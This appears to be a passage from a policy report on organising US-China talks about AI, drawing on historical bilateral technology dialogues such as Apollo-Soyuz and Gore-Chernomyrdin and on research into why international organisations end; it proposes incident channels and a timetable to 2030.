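A hotline is useless if one side doesn't answer, and China has left American military calls unanswered in several crises. There is little evidence to weigh against this record. *Call Me Maybe*, a review of hotlines written for charitable donors, found few data and high uncertainty about whether hotlines work. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, think the centres have proved their worth but concede that their contribution is hard to measure.

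Unlike a call about a balloon or a patrol aircraft, an alert about an AI incident can help the recipient even without a reply. The alert about the port, for example, contains addresses that Chinese technicians can block. Officials should write every alert so that it is useful without an answer. However, the sender benefits less from an unanswered alert, and a government that expects only silence may eventually stop sending them.

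Practice would remove many of the ordinary reasons for silence. Operators of the Cold War hotline sent test messages every hour, and the American messages included passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that staff at the risk reduction centres contact each other every two hours to test their line. An AI channel could start with a daily test, a monthly practice alert and an annual exercise that includes companies. One of the monthly alerts should come without notice on a public holiday.

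Real but routine messages would be even better practice. The two sides could use the channel to report dangerous flaws that AI models have found in open-source software. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China to rate twelve topics, and using AI to repair such flaws was one of only two that they thought more likely than not to produce a useful dialogue. According to FAS, the hotline's designers worried that other business would make it less effective. That was reasonable for a line between heads of government, but an office that handles routine notices every week is more likely to have someone on duty when an urgent one arrives.

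Drills can reveal an expired key, a bad translation, an unstaffed desk or a company that doesn't know whom to call. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also propose that the two sides consult after each real incident, which could expose problems that an exercise misses. But drills can't stop a leader from ordering silence to show anger, or a company from hiding an embarrassing failure.

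People exchanging forms also cannot keep up with automated systems. Jiang fears that one country's automated cyber defences could respond to suspicious activity, and the other's could treat that response as an attack, before anyone intervenes. An alert that takes 100 minutes would arrive long after the first automated exchanges. It could still reach the officials deciding whether to retaliate, provided neither government has automated that decision too.

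## How other technology dialogues between two governments were organised

Incident warnings, model testing and rules for drones need different officials, so Washington and Beijing also have to decide how to coordinate the groups that handle them. The United States has dealt with this problem in technology dialogues with India, the European Union and Moscow. China now has a dialogue on AI with Britain.

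### India: two national security advisers

In January 2023 the American and Indian national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, launched the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which covered subjects including chips, AI and quantum computing. The main obstacles to cooperation were American export licences and Indian purchasing rules. No single ministry controlled both, but an adviser who sees the leader every day can press several ministries at once.

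The advisers held their second formal meeting in New Delhi in June 2024, almost a year and a half after the first, according to Breaking Defense (2024). They met again in January 2025, two weeks before Sullivan left office, for what the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025) called a "capstone meeting". Between meetings, their staffs followed the work while ministries and companies ran the projects.

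Companies played a large part in the initiative, and Carnegie India (2025) lists investments by American firms among its specific results. Semi-official meetings also brought together officials, executives and experts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists one in March 2025, four more closed-door meetings around that time, and several organised by industry bodies.

President Trump and Prime Minister Modi renamed the initiative TRUST in February 2025. It is based on joint statements, not a treaty, but has continued through a change of president and a long dispute over tariffs. Doval discussed it in May 2026 with Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, according to The Tribune's *US State Secy Rubio meets NSA Doval*.

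### The European Union: ten working groups

The US-EU Trade and Technology Council began in June 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service, its five leads were the US Trade Representative, the US Secretaries of Commerce and State, and the European commissioners for trade and competition. American agencies and departments of the European Commission chaired ten working groups. The leads had met six times by April 2024, alternating between the United States and Europe.

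The EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) started slowly. According to Chatham House's *What is the TTC?* (2022), the first meeting set the agenda, the second defined the scope of the work, and only the third, 15 months after the first, concentrated on results. The two sides kept some subjects out of the council, such as competition policy, which had its own dialogue.

The last meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council produced a plan for the American AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) to talk regularly with the EU's AI Office, as Nordot's *A look back on a three-years dialogue* reported. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?* found the working groups useful for exchanging information but the council largely ineffective at settling serious disagreements. Companies could send position papers to individual working groups, but the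 American Chamber of Commerce to the EU still wanted simpler workstreams and better access for outsiders (AmCham EU's *The future of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024)).

The council never held a seventh meeting. The European Commission now describes it as "no longer active" and has set 30 September 2026 as the closing date for the website where companies had posted their papers.

### Apollo-Soyuz: engineers with secrets to keep

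At the Moscow summit of May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a short agreement on space, which provided for an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz to dock in orbit in 1975. The two governments signed a separate science and technology agreement to cover other research at the same summit.

Glynn Lunney of NASA and Konstantin Bushuyev, a senior Soviet spacecraft designer, ran the Apollo-Soyuz project as technical directors. Five working groups dealt with mission planning, guidance, the docking mechanism, communications, and life support. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1975) describes how the groups worked. Each kept the same chairs throughout, while other members changed with the task. Most groups met three or four times a year, including two sessions when all five met at the same time and could pass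 problems to each other.

NASA had insisted on regular contact before it would recommend the flight to Nixon. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978) recounts that George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, went to Moscow in April 1972 and complained that the Soviets had not responded to proposals for regular telephone calls. He warned that he might advise against the project without firm agreement on how to organise it. The visit produced 17 agreed points, reproduced in *Background on Rendezvous and Docking Agreements* (NASA and USSR Academy of Sciences, 1972). Each country would control its own spacecraft and consult the other about joint manoeuvres. In an emergency, the country whose spacecraft had the problem would choose from responses both had planned in advance. From April 1973, the technical directors spoke by telephone every two weeks.

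The Soviet space programme was secret and closely tied to missile work, so its engineers could not freely share their files. NASA's planners therefore decided how much they needed to know about a piece of equipment based on its distance from the point where the two spacecraft would touch.

| Equipment | What the other side needed | How it got this |
|---|---|---|
| Docking mechanism | An exact fit | Shared dimensions, exchanged seals, joint tests |
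| Radios | A working connection | Finished equipment from NASA |
| Life support | Evidence that the air was safe | Agreed limits, tests that visitors could watch |
| Equipment far from the joint work | General confidence | Assurances, flight records |

The Soviet docking mechanism used motor-driven screws and the American one used motor-driven cables, but the parts that met had to match. The two sides exchanged the critical dimensions, and neither could change them without the other's approval. The safety panel noted that the Soviet mechanism was, for practical purposes, the only Soviet flight hardware that Americans had examined closely.

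NASA lent the Soviets finished radios rather than giving them specifications to build their own. It also built the equipment that Apollo needed to use the Soviet frequency. *The Partnership* explains that the planners knew the Apollo radio was nearly obsolete but thought its design might still contain ideas worth protecting.

By early 1975 the engineers had about 125 documents describing the points where their equipment interacted. Most covered narrow questions, such as the loads on the docking ring or the results of one test. An engineer who wanted more information generally had to show why a safe joint flight required it.

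The Americans worried, for example, that Apollo's powerful radio might set off the explosive devices on Soyuz. They did only a limited review of the devices, but the Soviets tested them against radio energy with a margin of 20 to 30 decibels, or 100 to 1,000 times the power, and none of the devices fired. The tests resolved the safety concern without a full description of the design.

The Americans sometimes accepted limited information. They knew little about the seals between the modules of Soyuz, for example, and the safety panel was confident in them mainly because they would already have held in space for some time before any astronaut came aboard.

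### Where the arrangement strained

Language differences slowed the work. One American chairman noted that the groups could not trust the translations, and another found that a diagram often immediately cleared up confusion caused by a written paragraph. In July 1972, after a day of argument about which country should launch first, an American planner asked an interpreter to read a Soviet proposal aloud overnight. The planner learned that the Soviets would have a second Soyuz ready to launch, which nobody had mentioned during the argument (*The Partnership*).

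The Soviets were also sometimes slow to share information that the Americans clearly needed. At a meeting in June 1973, they were reluctant to give details of Soyuz's control system, although earlier documents had called for these details. The Soviet specialist brought the data to Houston the next month.

The hardest case was Soyuz 11, whose three cosmonauts had died in 1971 when the cabin lost its air. Bushuyev gave the Americans a full account only in October 1973. A valve had opened during the descent because explosive charges fired all at once instead of in sequence. American specialists confirmed that the explanation fitted the flight data, though those data also came from the Soviets. Bushuyev had told the Americans more than safety required, since the fault could not have endangered the crews while the spacecraft were docked. He apparently had to persuade many people in Moscow first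 (*The Partnership*).

Other assurances were less convincing. Bushuyev described the flight of the Salyut 2 space station as normal, but American tracking stations reported that it had broken into many pieces. Low raised the matter at the same October meeting and got only a partial answer. The Americans could at least tell that something was wrong because they had tracked the station themselves.

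Soviet officials put a lot of work into secrecy. Declassified papers described in The Space Review's *Handshakes and histories* show that in December 1972 they ordered a new control centre that Americans could visit without seeing military work nearby. They also drew up a list of employees who could meet Americans, and took the people on it off military projects. KGB representatives were to oversee these measures.

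In 1974 the Soviets offered to give NASA five days' notice of a rehearsal flight for the Apollo-Soyuz mission if NASA kept the information from the press. NASA declined because it did not want to withhold news about a joint activity. It began tracking the flight after the Soviets reported the launch (*The Partnership*).

The Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft docked in July 1975. A month earlier, a CIA official had told senators that neither country would gain much technically, though the Soviets would benefit from seeing how Americans trained. Senator William Proxmire, a longtime critic of NASA, still thought the flight risky and of little use to the United States. Plans for another flight faded as relations worsened, and the two countries' spacecraft did not meet in orbit again for two decades.

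### Could AI testers work this way?

AI testers could copy much of the method. A test procedure or an incident form would be the part that has to match exactly, and both sides would need to know every detail of it. One side could give the other a finished testing program, as NASA lent its radios, and receive the results without seeing the model. Anyone who asked for more information would have to explain which safety question it would answer. Each chair would keep a written list of open requests so that a reluctant delegation couldn't ignore one.

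The comparison with AI has limits. A false statement about the air in Soyuz would have endangered Soviet cosmonauts as well as American astronauts, and the flight would soon have exposed it, whereas an AI developer who misreports a test may suffer no harm for years. Apollo was also nearing retirement, but details of how a laboratory tests its newest model could help a competitor build a newer one.

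Testers can partly make up for the missing flight by starting with an open model, which neither side has to hide. Both sides could download it, run the same published test and compare their scores. A large difference would mean that somebody had misunderstood the procedure or described it wrongly. Once the scores agreed, each side would have better reason to believe the other's account of a test on a closed model, though neither could rule out cheating.

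### Moscow in the 1990s: a vice president and a prime minister

In 1993, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin created a joint commission on economic and technological cooperation, led by Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin. According to a White House (1994) briefing, its purpose was to carry out what the presidents had already agreed and remove obstacles. Gore and Chernomyrdin met about twice a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow.

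Ministers did most of the work in committees. The governments added committees when they saw a need, and there were eight by 1997. For example, the acting US energy secretary and Russia's atomic energy minister chaired the energy committee and signed a statement on protecting nuclear materials (Cerniello, *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission Expands Cooperative Measures*, 1997). At the January 1996 session, Gore and Chernomyrdin signed three documents themselves and left the others to committee chairs and ministers (RFE/RL, *Agreements and Statements of Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission*, 1996).

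The commission could produce agreements even when relations were strained. In December 1994, the two countries signed 15 while at odds over the former Yugoslavia and NATO's expansion (Deseret News' *Gore signs series of pacts with Russians* (1994)). Each session gave officials a deadline, and neither leader wanted to arrive with nothing to sign. This pressure can also produce agreements of little value, so the number signed is weak evidence of success. The cooperation between the American space shuttle and the Russian station Mir is better evidence, because astronauts and cosmonauts flew as part of it.

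Giving one channel so much authority had a drawback. In 1995 Gore and Chernomyrdin privately agreed that Russia would end its arms sales to Iran by the end of 1999 and that the United States would not impose sanctions over existing contracts. When the terms became public in 2000, members of Congress objected that the administration had kept the text from them. A private deal over AI chips would probably cause a similar dispute.

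Chernomyrdin lost his post in March 1998, less than two weeks after the commission's tenth session. Gore continued the work with Chernomyrdin's successors and met Prime Minister Sergei Stepashin in July 1999 to review it, according to the White House's *Joint Statement of the US-Russian Joint Commission* (1999). The Bush administration did not continue the commission after 2001.

### China and Britain

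China and Britain held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, a director at the British Foreign Office, co-chaired it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists officials from China's economic planning commission, science and industry ministries, and Cyberspace Administration. The British side included officials from its science and technology department and the Cabinet Office. Many of the relevant regulators therefore joined the two diplomats. As far as anyone has reported, this was not the case at the trade-led New York exchange.

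The China-UK AI dialogue had modest results. Sun (2025), in *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development*, reported an agreement to pursue practical cooperation, but neither government announced working groups or a legal text. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) dates a dialogue to 20 May 2026. This may have been a second yearly round, but the place, chairs and calendar day are the same as in Sun's report, which leaves some doubt.

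Britain and China discuss related subjects in other forums. In January 2026 their security officials set up a forum on cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026). Their financial regulators have a new working group that reports to the British finance minister and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to the UK government's *First UK-China Financial Working Group joint readout*. The foreign ministers hold a separate strategic dialogue.

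### The five cases side by side

| | US-India initiative | US-EU council | Apollo-Soyuz | Gore-Chernomyrdin commission | China-UK AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | National security advisers | Three US cabinet members, two EU commissioners | Two technical directors | Vice president, prime minister | Two foreign ministry officials |
| Rank | Leaders' close advisers | Ministerial | Senior engineers | Just below the presidents | Senior civil servants |
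| Working groups | By subject and project | Ten | Five, plus one for the managers | Eight committees by 1997 | None announced |
| Rhythm | Advisers met 7 to 17 months apart | Six meetings in under three years | Three or four a year per group | About twice a year | One meeting, perhaps two |
| Secretariat | Advisers' staffs | No joint office | A project office on each side | The two leaders' staffs | Foreign ministries |
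| Companies | Investors and advisers | Sent position papers | Built equipment under contract | Had a business development committee | No role announced |
| Legal basis | Joint statements | Summit statement | Government agreement | Decision of the presidents | None published |
| Outputs | Investment, defence and space projects | Shared technical approaches | Docking system, joint flight | Nuclear security, joint spaceflight | Promise of practical cooperation |
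| Outcome | Continues as TRUST | Inactive since 2024 | Ended after the flight | Ended in 2001 | Appears to continue |

None of the five dialogues had a joint secretariat with its own staff. Each government used officials it already employed. Apollo-Soyuz came closest to having a joint secretariat, since its two project offices exchanged documents almost continuously. The lack of a joint secretariat does not seem to have caused the failures.

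### What does not carry over from partners

The US-India initiative aimed to strengthen both countries through joint production and investment, and companies had good reason to help. Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI, so a US-China group can't measure its success by new factories or expect the same enthusiasm from companies.

The use of national security advisers as leads is also harder to copy in talks with China. They were useful in the talks with India because they could loosen export controls. With China, the same authority would make those controls a central topic, which the American side wants to avoid.

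The two governments also cannot start from shared political values, as the US-EU council did. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the council's last, called for "rights-respecting international technical standards". American and Chinese officials could argue for months over what that phrase requires of a chatbot. They would do better to agree on what a tester should record when a model tries to leave its test environment.

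Extra groups also cause fewer problems between partners. If one of the US-EU council's ten groups had little to do, it only wasted some officials' time. With China, every extra group means another list of members for security officials to check and another meeting that either side can cancel in protest. The council started slowly even though its members already trusted each other, which is a reason not to expect much from a US-China group in its first year.

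### Four ways to arrange the US-China talks

The governments could put all their AI discussions in one existing channel, most likely the trade talks. Officials would have only one meeting schedule to protect, and Bessent and He could take decisions straight to their presidents. The British financial group shows that He's office is used to receiving reports from specialists. But the Treasury can't tell the Pentagon how to operate drones or the FBI which suspects to pursue, and if the trade talks stopped, the AI discussions would too.

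The United States and China could split the items among several channels, much as Britain and China do. Police would handle fraud, naval officers would handle drones, and testers would handle testing, so each group could carry out what it agreed. A dispute in one channel would not stop the others. But nobody would be responsible for the whole, since neither government has a single office in charge of AI. Police, officers and testers might each define an AI incident differently, and an event that met none of their definitions could go unreported.

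A **combined dialogue with working groups** would give the specialists a deadline and two senior leads to take disputes to. Among dialogues between rival governments, the Gore-Chernomyrdin commission is the best evidence for this design, and the United States and China used a similar one in their Strategic and Economic Dialogue. However, the design depends heavily on the two leads, and either government can easily show displeasure by cancelling a high-level meeting. It also encourages governments to tie issues in one group to issues in another.

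A **separate AI body** would resemble the Apollo-Soyuz project, with permanent chairs, its own documents and frequent calls. Its members would get to know each other's terms and habits, and their work would be less tied to tariff disputes. Each government could also choose people who know little about military systems, as the Soviets did. But Apollo-Soyuz had a signed agreement and a launch date, and missing that date would have publicly embarrassed both countries. The 2024 AI talks in Geneva had none of these and lapsed after one meeting.

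For the next year or two, a small combined dialogue on civilian AI looks best, with military questions and criminal cases left in their own channels. It should begin with one working group on testing and past incidents, under Bessent and He, and add a second to manage the incident channel once that channel is running. The Gore-Chernomyrdin commission also started small and added groups over time, while the US-EU council started with all ten of its groups. A separate body would make sense later if the testers found a task that needed constant joint work, such as maintaining a shared collection of tests.

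Each government would also need one official who receives the minutes from every channel that discusses AI, including the police and military ones. That official could first compare how each channel defines an incident, then ask the working group to settle any differences before the first real alert.

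## Keeping a dialogue alive through changes of government

The AI Dialogue depends almost entirely on Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng, who will probably all have left their posts by the spring of 2029. The White House has changed hands six times since 1993, each time to the other party. The main economic dialogues with China survived the first three changes, but none has come through a change in working order since then.

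### From one administration to the next

The oldest of these dialogues was the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade (JCCT), which began in 1983 and dealt with trade complaints and business opportunities. Its seventh session, in 1992, followed a gap of four years, according to *U.S.-China Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade* (2008), a US Commerce Department fact sheet. The main cause was probably Washington's suspension of high-level contacts after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. The session took place in December, a few weeks before Bill Clinton became president. Clinton kept the commission, and in 1994 the two governments gave it working groups on seven subjects, from energy to statistics.

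The JCCT also survived the 2001 handover, and in 2002 it added a dialogue on insurance. The Commerce Department counted 19 meetings in the first 25 years. The commission then met eight more times by November 2016, about once a year, so its meetings were most regular in the years just before they stopped.

President George W. Bush and Hu Jintao added the Strategic Economic Dialogue in 2006, under Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Vice Premier Wu Yi. A separate Senior Dialogue covered foreign policy. Barack Obama kept both dialogues, though he could have dropped them as Bush's projects. He and Hu combined them, as China-US Focus recounts, and announced the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED) ten weeks after Obama's inauguration. The merger raised the foreign policy talks to the level of the Secretary of State, according to a discussion in The China Project's *What the U.S. got out of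 China engagement through the S&ED*.

Two weeks after Donald Trump's first election, Vice Premier Wang Yang called for a "smooth transition" of economic relations to the next administration at the JCCT's 27th session, according to China Daily's *China, US starts high-level dialogue for more economic cooperation* (2016). China Daily's *China, US expect more cooperation in next JCCT* (2016) reported that the US Trade Representative, Michael Froman, called the commission a "cornerstone". His office published a joint list of results that included a JCCT meeting on steel planned for 2017. But the 27th session was the last. Nobody seems to have announced the commission's end, and in 2017 ICAS, a Washington think tank, still expected it to take up regulatory questions that a new economic dialogue had left out.

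That new dialogue was one of four that Trump and Xi created in April 2017 to replace the S&ED, covering diplomacy and security, economics, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and social and cultural issues. The Trump administration originally meant to expand regular ministerial talks, according to The Diplomat (2023). The first session brought no announced progress on trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Issues* (2017). In July, Claire Reade of CSIS warned in comments collected by the Carnegie Endowment that restrictions on particular industries might come soon. In August, the United States opened the investigation of Chinese technology practices that led to the tariffs of 2018. Three of the dialogues met only once. The fourth, on diplomacy and security, met again in November 2018 after a delay, Panda reported in *US-China diplomatic and security talks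 fail to produce a way out*.

Joe Biden therefore inherited no working dialogue in 2021. Chinese Vice Premier Liu He did not speak with the new US Trade Representative and Treasury Secretary until late May and early June, about nine months after the two sides had last spoken, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China economic talks ‘infinitely far away’ with ‘emphasis on competition over cooperation’*. The economic and financial working groups set up under Biden began in 2023. There is no public sign that either has met since January 2025.

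| US handover | Dialogue | Outcome | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, Bush to Clinton | JCCT | Continued | It had just resumed, and both sides wanted trade |
| 2001, Clinton to Bush | JCCT | Continued | China was joining the World Trade Organization |
| 2009, Bush to Obama | JCCT | Continued | Yearly work on trade complaints |
| 2009, Bush to Obama | Strategic Economic Dialogue | Renamed and merged | Obama wanted foreign policy in the same forum |
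| 2017, Obama to Trump | S&ED | Ended, with four successors | Trump wanted a new format and faster results |
| 2017, Obama to Trump | JCCT | Lapsed | Its subjects moved to the new economic dialogue |
| 2021, Trump to Biden | Four dialogues of 2017 | Had already lapsed, not revived | Trade war, pandemic, Biden's doubts about large dialogues |
| 2025, Biden to Trump | Working groups of 2023 | Apparently lapsed | New trade talks took over the same leads' time |

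A change of party can't explain the difference, because the party in power changed at all six handovers. Washington's opinion of such talks changed more. By 2017 many Americans thought the S&ED had done little to alter China's economic practices, a complaint the South China Morning Post's *How have US-China talks failed and succeeded in recent years?* also records. But in 2021, four years after the dialogue ended, a report by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy credited it with "significant benefits" for the United States, according to Yicai Global's *The Case for Sustained Sino-US Engagement*.

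Under every president since 2006, the US Treasury Secretary has dealt with a Chinese vice premier on economic matters, though the talks have had at least five names. But with each change of government, the two sides lose working-level officials who know each other's terminology and how to reach each other. The financial regulators' contact list of August 2024, for example, is of little use if nobody has updated it.

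Chinese handovers have disrupted dialogue less. Wang Yang took over the economic side of the S&ED from Wang Qishan in March 2013, and the dialogue met that July. He Lifeng became vice premier in March 2023, and the new working groups followed that September. Both handovers took place under the same ruling party, and each successor wanted to continue the talks.

### How international organisations die

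Six handovers are too few to test a theory, but there is much more data on formal international organisations. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 of them founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218, or 39 percent, no longer existed in 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within their first 20 years.

An organisation counted as dead if its members dissolved it, another body replaced or absorbed it, or it had been inactive for more than ten years. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, members dissolved 58, and 40 merged with other bodies or were absorbed by them. Another 48 became inactive, and only four ended because their founding treaties expired.

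Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model to find out which kinds of organisation last longest. The hazard is the risk that an organisation that has survived so far will die in the next short period. The model estimates how much each feature multiplies that risk, holding the other measured features constant. Technical and scientific bodies had about 0.60 times the risk of economic ones (a coefficient of −0.507), or about 40 percent less. When replaced and merged organisations were counted as survivors, technical and scientific bodies had 0.47 times the risk of economic ones, and security organisations had about 1.8 times the risk.

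Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, applied a similar model to 150 organisations and found that staff size mattered most. In their main model for the years after 1945, organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a risk of death about 89 percent lower. That figure is probably too high. Staff numbers were often missing for organisations that had failed, and Debre and Dijkstra classed these as small unless the literature suggested a sizeable staff. Some may therefore count as small mainly because they left few records. Governments also tend to give more staff to organisations they already want to keep.

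Their other results give little support for relying on clever drafting. Clauses that let members amend a treaty, leave it or set an end date had no measurable effect on survival. Wars between members and falling national incomes had no clear effect either. By contrast, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death. The two studies use different samples and definitions, so neither settles the matter.

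An organisation can also survive without working. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted 70 economic organisations by whether they were active and whether their members traded as much as a standard model predicted. The model took into account the size of the members' economies, the distance between them, and whether they shared a border, language or colonial past. About 52 percent of the organisations were alive and 10 percent were dead. The remaining 38 percent were "zombies", which were still somewhat active although their members traded less than predicted. Some of these may work better than the label suggests, because trade can fall short for reasons no secretariat controls. Gray argues that organisations work when they can attract good staff and let them act.

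None of these percentages applies directly to US-China dialogues, because all three datasets require at least three member states and, at some point, a secretariat. *Cooperation under autonomy* describes a closer comparison: informal bodies such as the G20, whose high-level members meet regularly without a treaty or permanent secretariat. Even there, the others can continue when one government loses interest, whereas a US-China dialogue needs both governments. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally end organisations, because no single member is usually critical.

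Dialogues between two governments are therefore probably more fragile than the organisations in these studies, but they are also easier to restart. The JCCT resumed after four years because two ministers agreed to meet. The findings about staff and technical work seem the safest to apply here, since they match what happened to the US-China groups.

### A list that India and Pakistan exchange every January

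India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, according to GKToday's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List* (2026). On 1 January 2026 their diplomats still exchanged lists of nuclear sites, as they had every New Year's Day since 1992. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reported that it was the 35th exchange in a row.

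India and Pakistan signed the agreement underlying their annual exchange of nuclear installation lists on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991. It forbids each country to attack the other's nuclear installations and requires each to tell the other where they are. A Pakistani official gives a list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad, and at the same time an Indian official gives one to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities*, 2026). The exchange requires no travel or negotiation, and neither side appears to make a concession.

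The agreement between India and Pakistan sets the date for exchanging lists of nuclear sites each year, so no minister has to propose it. Each government also has its own reason to continue, because its list identifies the sites it doesn't want the other to bomb. The exchanges continued through the Kargil fighting of 1999 and the military standoff of 2001–02.

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, a much more ambitious agreement between the same countries, has held up less well. It has detailed rules and a permanent commission, and it survived several wars, but India suspended its participation in April 2025 after an attack on tourists in Kashmir. Suspending cooperation on water puts pressure on Pakistan, whereas stopping the list would put almost no pressure on either country and would leave both with less protection.

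The exchange has limits. In 1992 each country reportedly left a uranium enrichment plant off its first list, and the exchange did not prevent the fighting in 2025. It has lasted partly because it requires so little of the two countries, neither of which inspects the other's sites under it.

Washington and Beijing could exchange contacts for AI incidents every year, as India and Pakistan do with lists of their nuclear facilities. Every 1 June, each embassy would hand over an updated list of duty offices, telephone numbers and encryption details, along with the agreed definitions of a reportable event. A list of telephone numbers is less sensitive than a list of reactors. If the exchange rested only on letters, it would have a weaker legal basis than the India-Pakistan one, but officials could start it within months.

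### Seven ways to make talks last

**A renewal date** forces officials to decide whether to continue an agreement. They have twice revived the US-China science agreement after it lapsed, most recently five weeks before Trump returned to office. It is also mildly encouraging that few organisations ended because they expired, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni does not say how many had an expiry date. The renewal date should fall at least a year away from any handover, since an outgoing government may hesitate to sign and a new one may not yet have appointed anybody who can.

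Fixed dates work best for tasks that officials can carry out without asking a minister each time. A fixed calendar kept the India-Pakistan exchange of lists going because a diplomat can simply hand over a list. It didn't keep the JCCT going after 2016, because each session needed a vice premier, two American cabinet members and results worth announcing.

Career staff can continue a task through a change of government even when their group breaks up, as American and Chinese drug police did with their 2024 joint investigation. But career posts aren't completely safe either, as the reported plan to close the State Department's office for science agreements suggests, so each side should have trained people in at least two agencies.

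**A budget or statute** makes it harder for a new administration to neglect a programme. In 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Congress kept funding the programme through the handovers of 1993, 2001 and 2009. American law could not guarantee Russian participation, however, and the programme ended in Russia in 2013 after Moscow declined to extend the agreement in its existing form. For AI, a small item in the annual spending law could pay for the testing centre's interpreters, travel and staff time, and would also show that Congress had accepted the work.

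Support in Congress helped Nunn and Lugar, who came from different parties. The Gore-Chernomyrdin commission lacked that support, and its private terms on Iran can't have helped, though they may not be why the next administration dropped it. Few members of Congress are likely to campaign for talks with China, but regular closed briefings for both parties would at least give them less reason to suspect a hidden deal over chips.

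A narrow technical task gives a group something to do when politicians have nothing to announce. The JCCT's subgroup on medicines and medical devices, founded in 1995, continued through the 2001 change of administration and had run nearly 20 exchanges between regulators and industry experts by 2008. But the financial working group was at least as technical, and it seems to have stopped in January 2025 along with the arrangement above it. Debre and Dijkstra also found that, compared with general organisations, those with a single task became more likely to cease to exist as they aged. An AI group should begin with testing methods and past incidents, but its co-chairs should be able to replace a finished task without asking for a new mandate.

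**Renaming** an inherited dialogue lets a new president take ownership of it. This worked for the S&ED in 2009, and more recently for the American technology initiative with India. It failed in 2017, when the two governments changed the name, structure and expectations at once. The AI Dialogue already has two names, and a president elected in 2028 may well drop "super intelligence". Officials should therefore identify the group's documents by number and date, so that they don't have to reopen them when the name changes.

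### Should talks outlast the governments that wanted them?

Critics could reasonably object to keeping a dialogue alive through a change of government, since a newly elected president may have promised to end talks with Beijing and voters would expect officials to obey. They could add that a dialogue nobody can stop may become one of Gray's zombies, using up experts' time and giving both governments an excuse not to attempt anything harder.

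But a quiet period does not always mean failure. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) argues that a stagnant organisation that keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority and memory until politics allows it to adapt. The argument is more convincing for channels that carry warnings than for general discussion. A duty desk that handles no alerts for two years may still be useful when one arrives, but two years of speeches probably produce little of lasting use.

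The two governments should let the contact list and test messages continue automatically unless a leader stops them. The working group should continue only if the governments renew it every few years, and the senior dialogue only if each new administration renews it.

### Who leaves, and when

The Chinese side is likely to change first. The Communist Party should hold its next congress in the autumn of 2027, when He Lifeng will be 72. The Party has usually retired members of the Politburo, its top leadership body of about two dozen people, who are 68 or older at a congress. Xi has allowed exceptions, so He Lifeng might stay, but planners shouldn't count on it. Government posts change later, at the legislature's March 2028 session.

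He could therefore spend about five months as an outgoing vice premier, as Liu He did. Liu left the Politburo in October 2022, remained vice premier until March 2023 and met Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen in Zurich in between. An outgoing vice premier can still hold a scheduled meeting, but may not be able to promise much. If Xi remains leader, the vice premier's successor will at least inherit a dialogue that Xi approved.

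The change will be larger on the American side. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so a new president takes office on 20 January 2029, and Bessent could leave well before then. The next Treasury Secretary may prefer to leave AI to someone else.

The slowdown may begin before anyone leaves. Cathy Wu of Old Dominion University and two co-authors found that foreign governments adjust their policies to a likely successor as an election or party congress approaches. American officials may save their proposals for He's replacement from the middle of 2027, and Chinese officials may wait for the next president from the middle of 2028. Together, these waits could take up half of the next two years. An approaching election was probably also one reason the second round of AI talks fell through in 2024.

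### A timetable to 2030

The timetable assumes that the small specialist group proposed for the trade channel first meets in February 2027. The dates matter less than having ordinary work under way before and after each handover.

| Date | Political event | Step for the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| By 10 January 2027 | Trade truce ends | Each side names a responsible office and a career deputy; both agree on the year's meetings |
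| February 2027 | None | First working group meeting; exchange of contact letters |
| 1 June 2027 | None | Embassies make the first yearly exchange of contacts and definitions |
| By September 2027 | Party congress approaching | The two sides sign a two-page text on tasks and offices, valid until 30 June 2030 |
| December 2027 | He Lifeng possibly on the way out | Specialists meet by video as usual |
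| March to May 2028 | New Chinese government | The American lead calls the new vice premier within 30 days; specialists meet in Beijing by the end of May |
| By September 2028 | US election campaign | Treasury and Commerce prepare handover files; both sides fix dates for early 2029 |
| December 2028 | Outgoing US administration | Specialists hold a technical session and make no new commitments |
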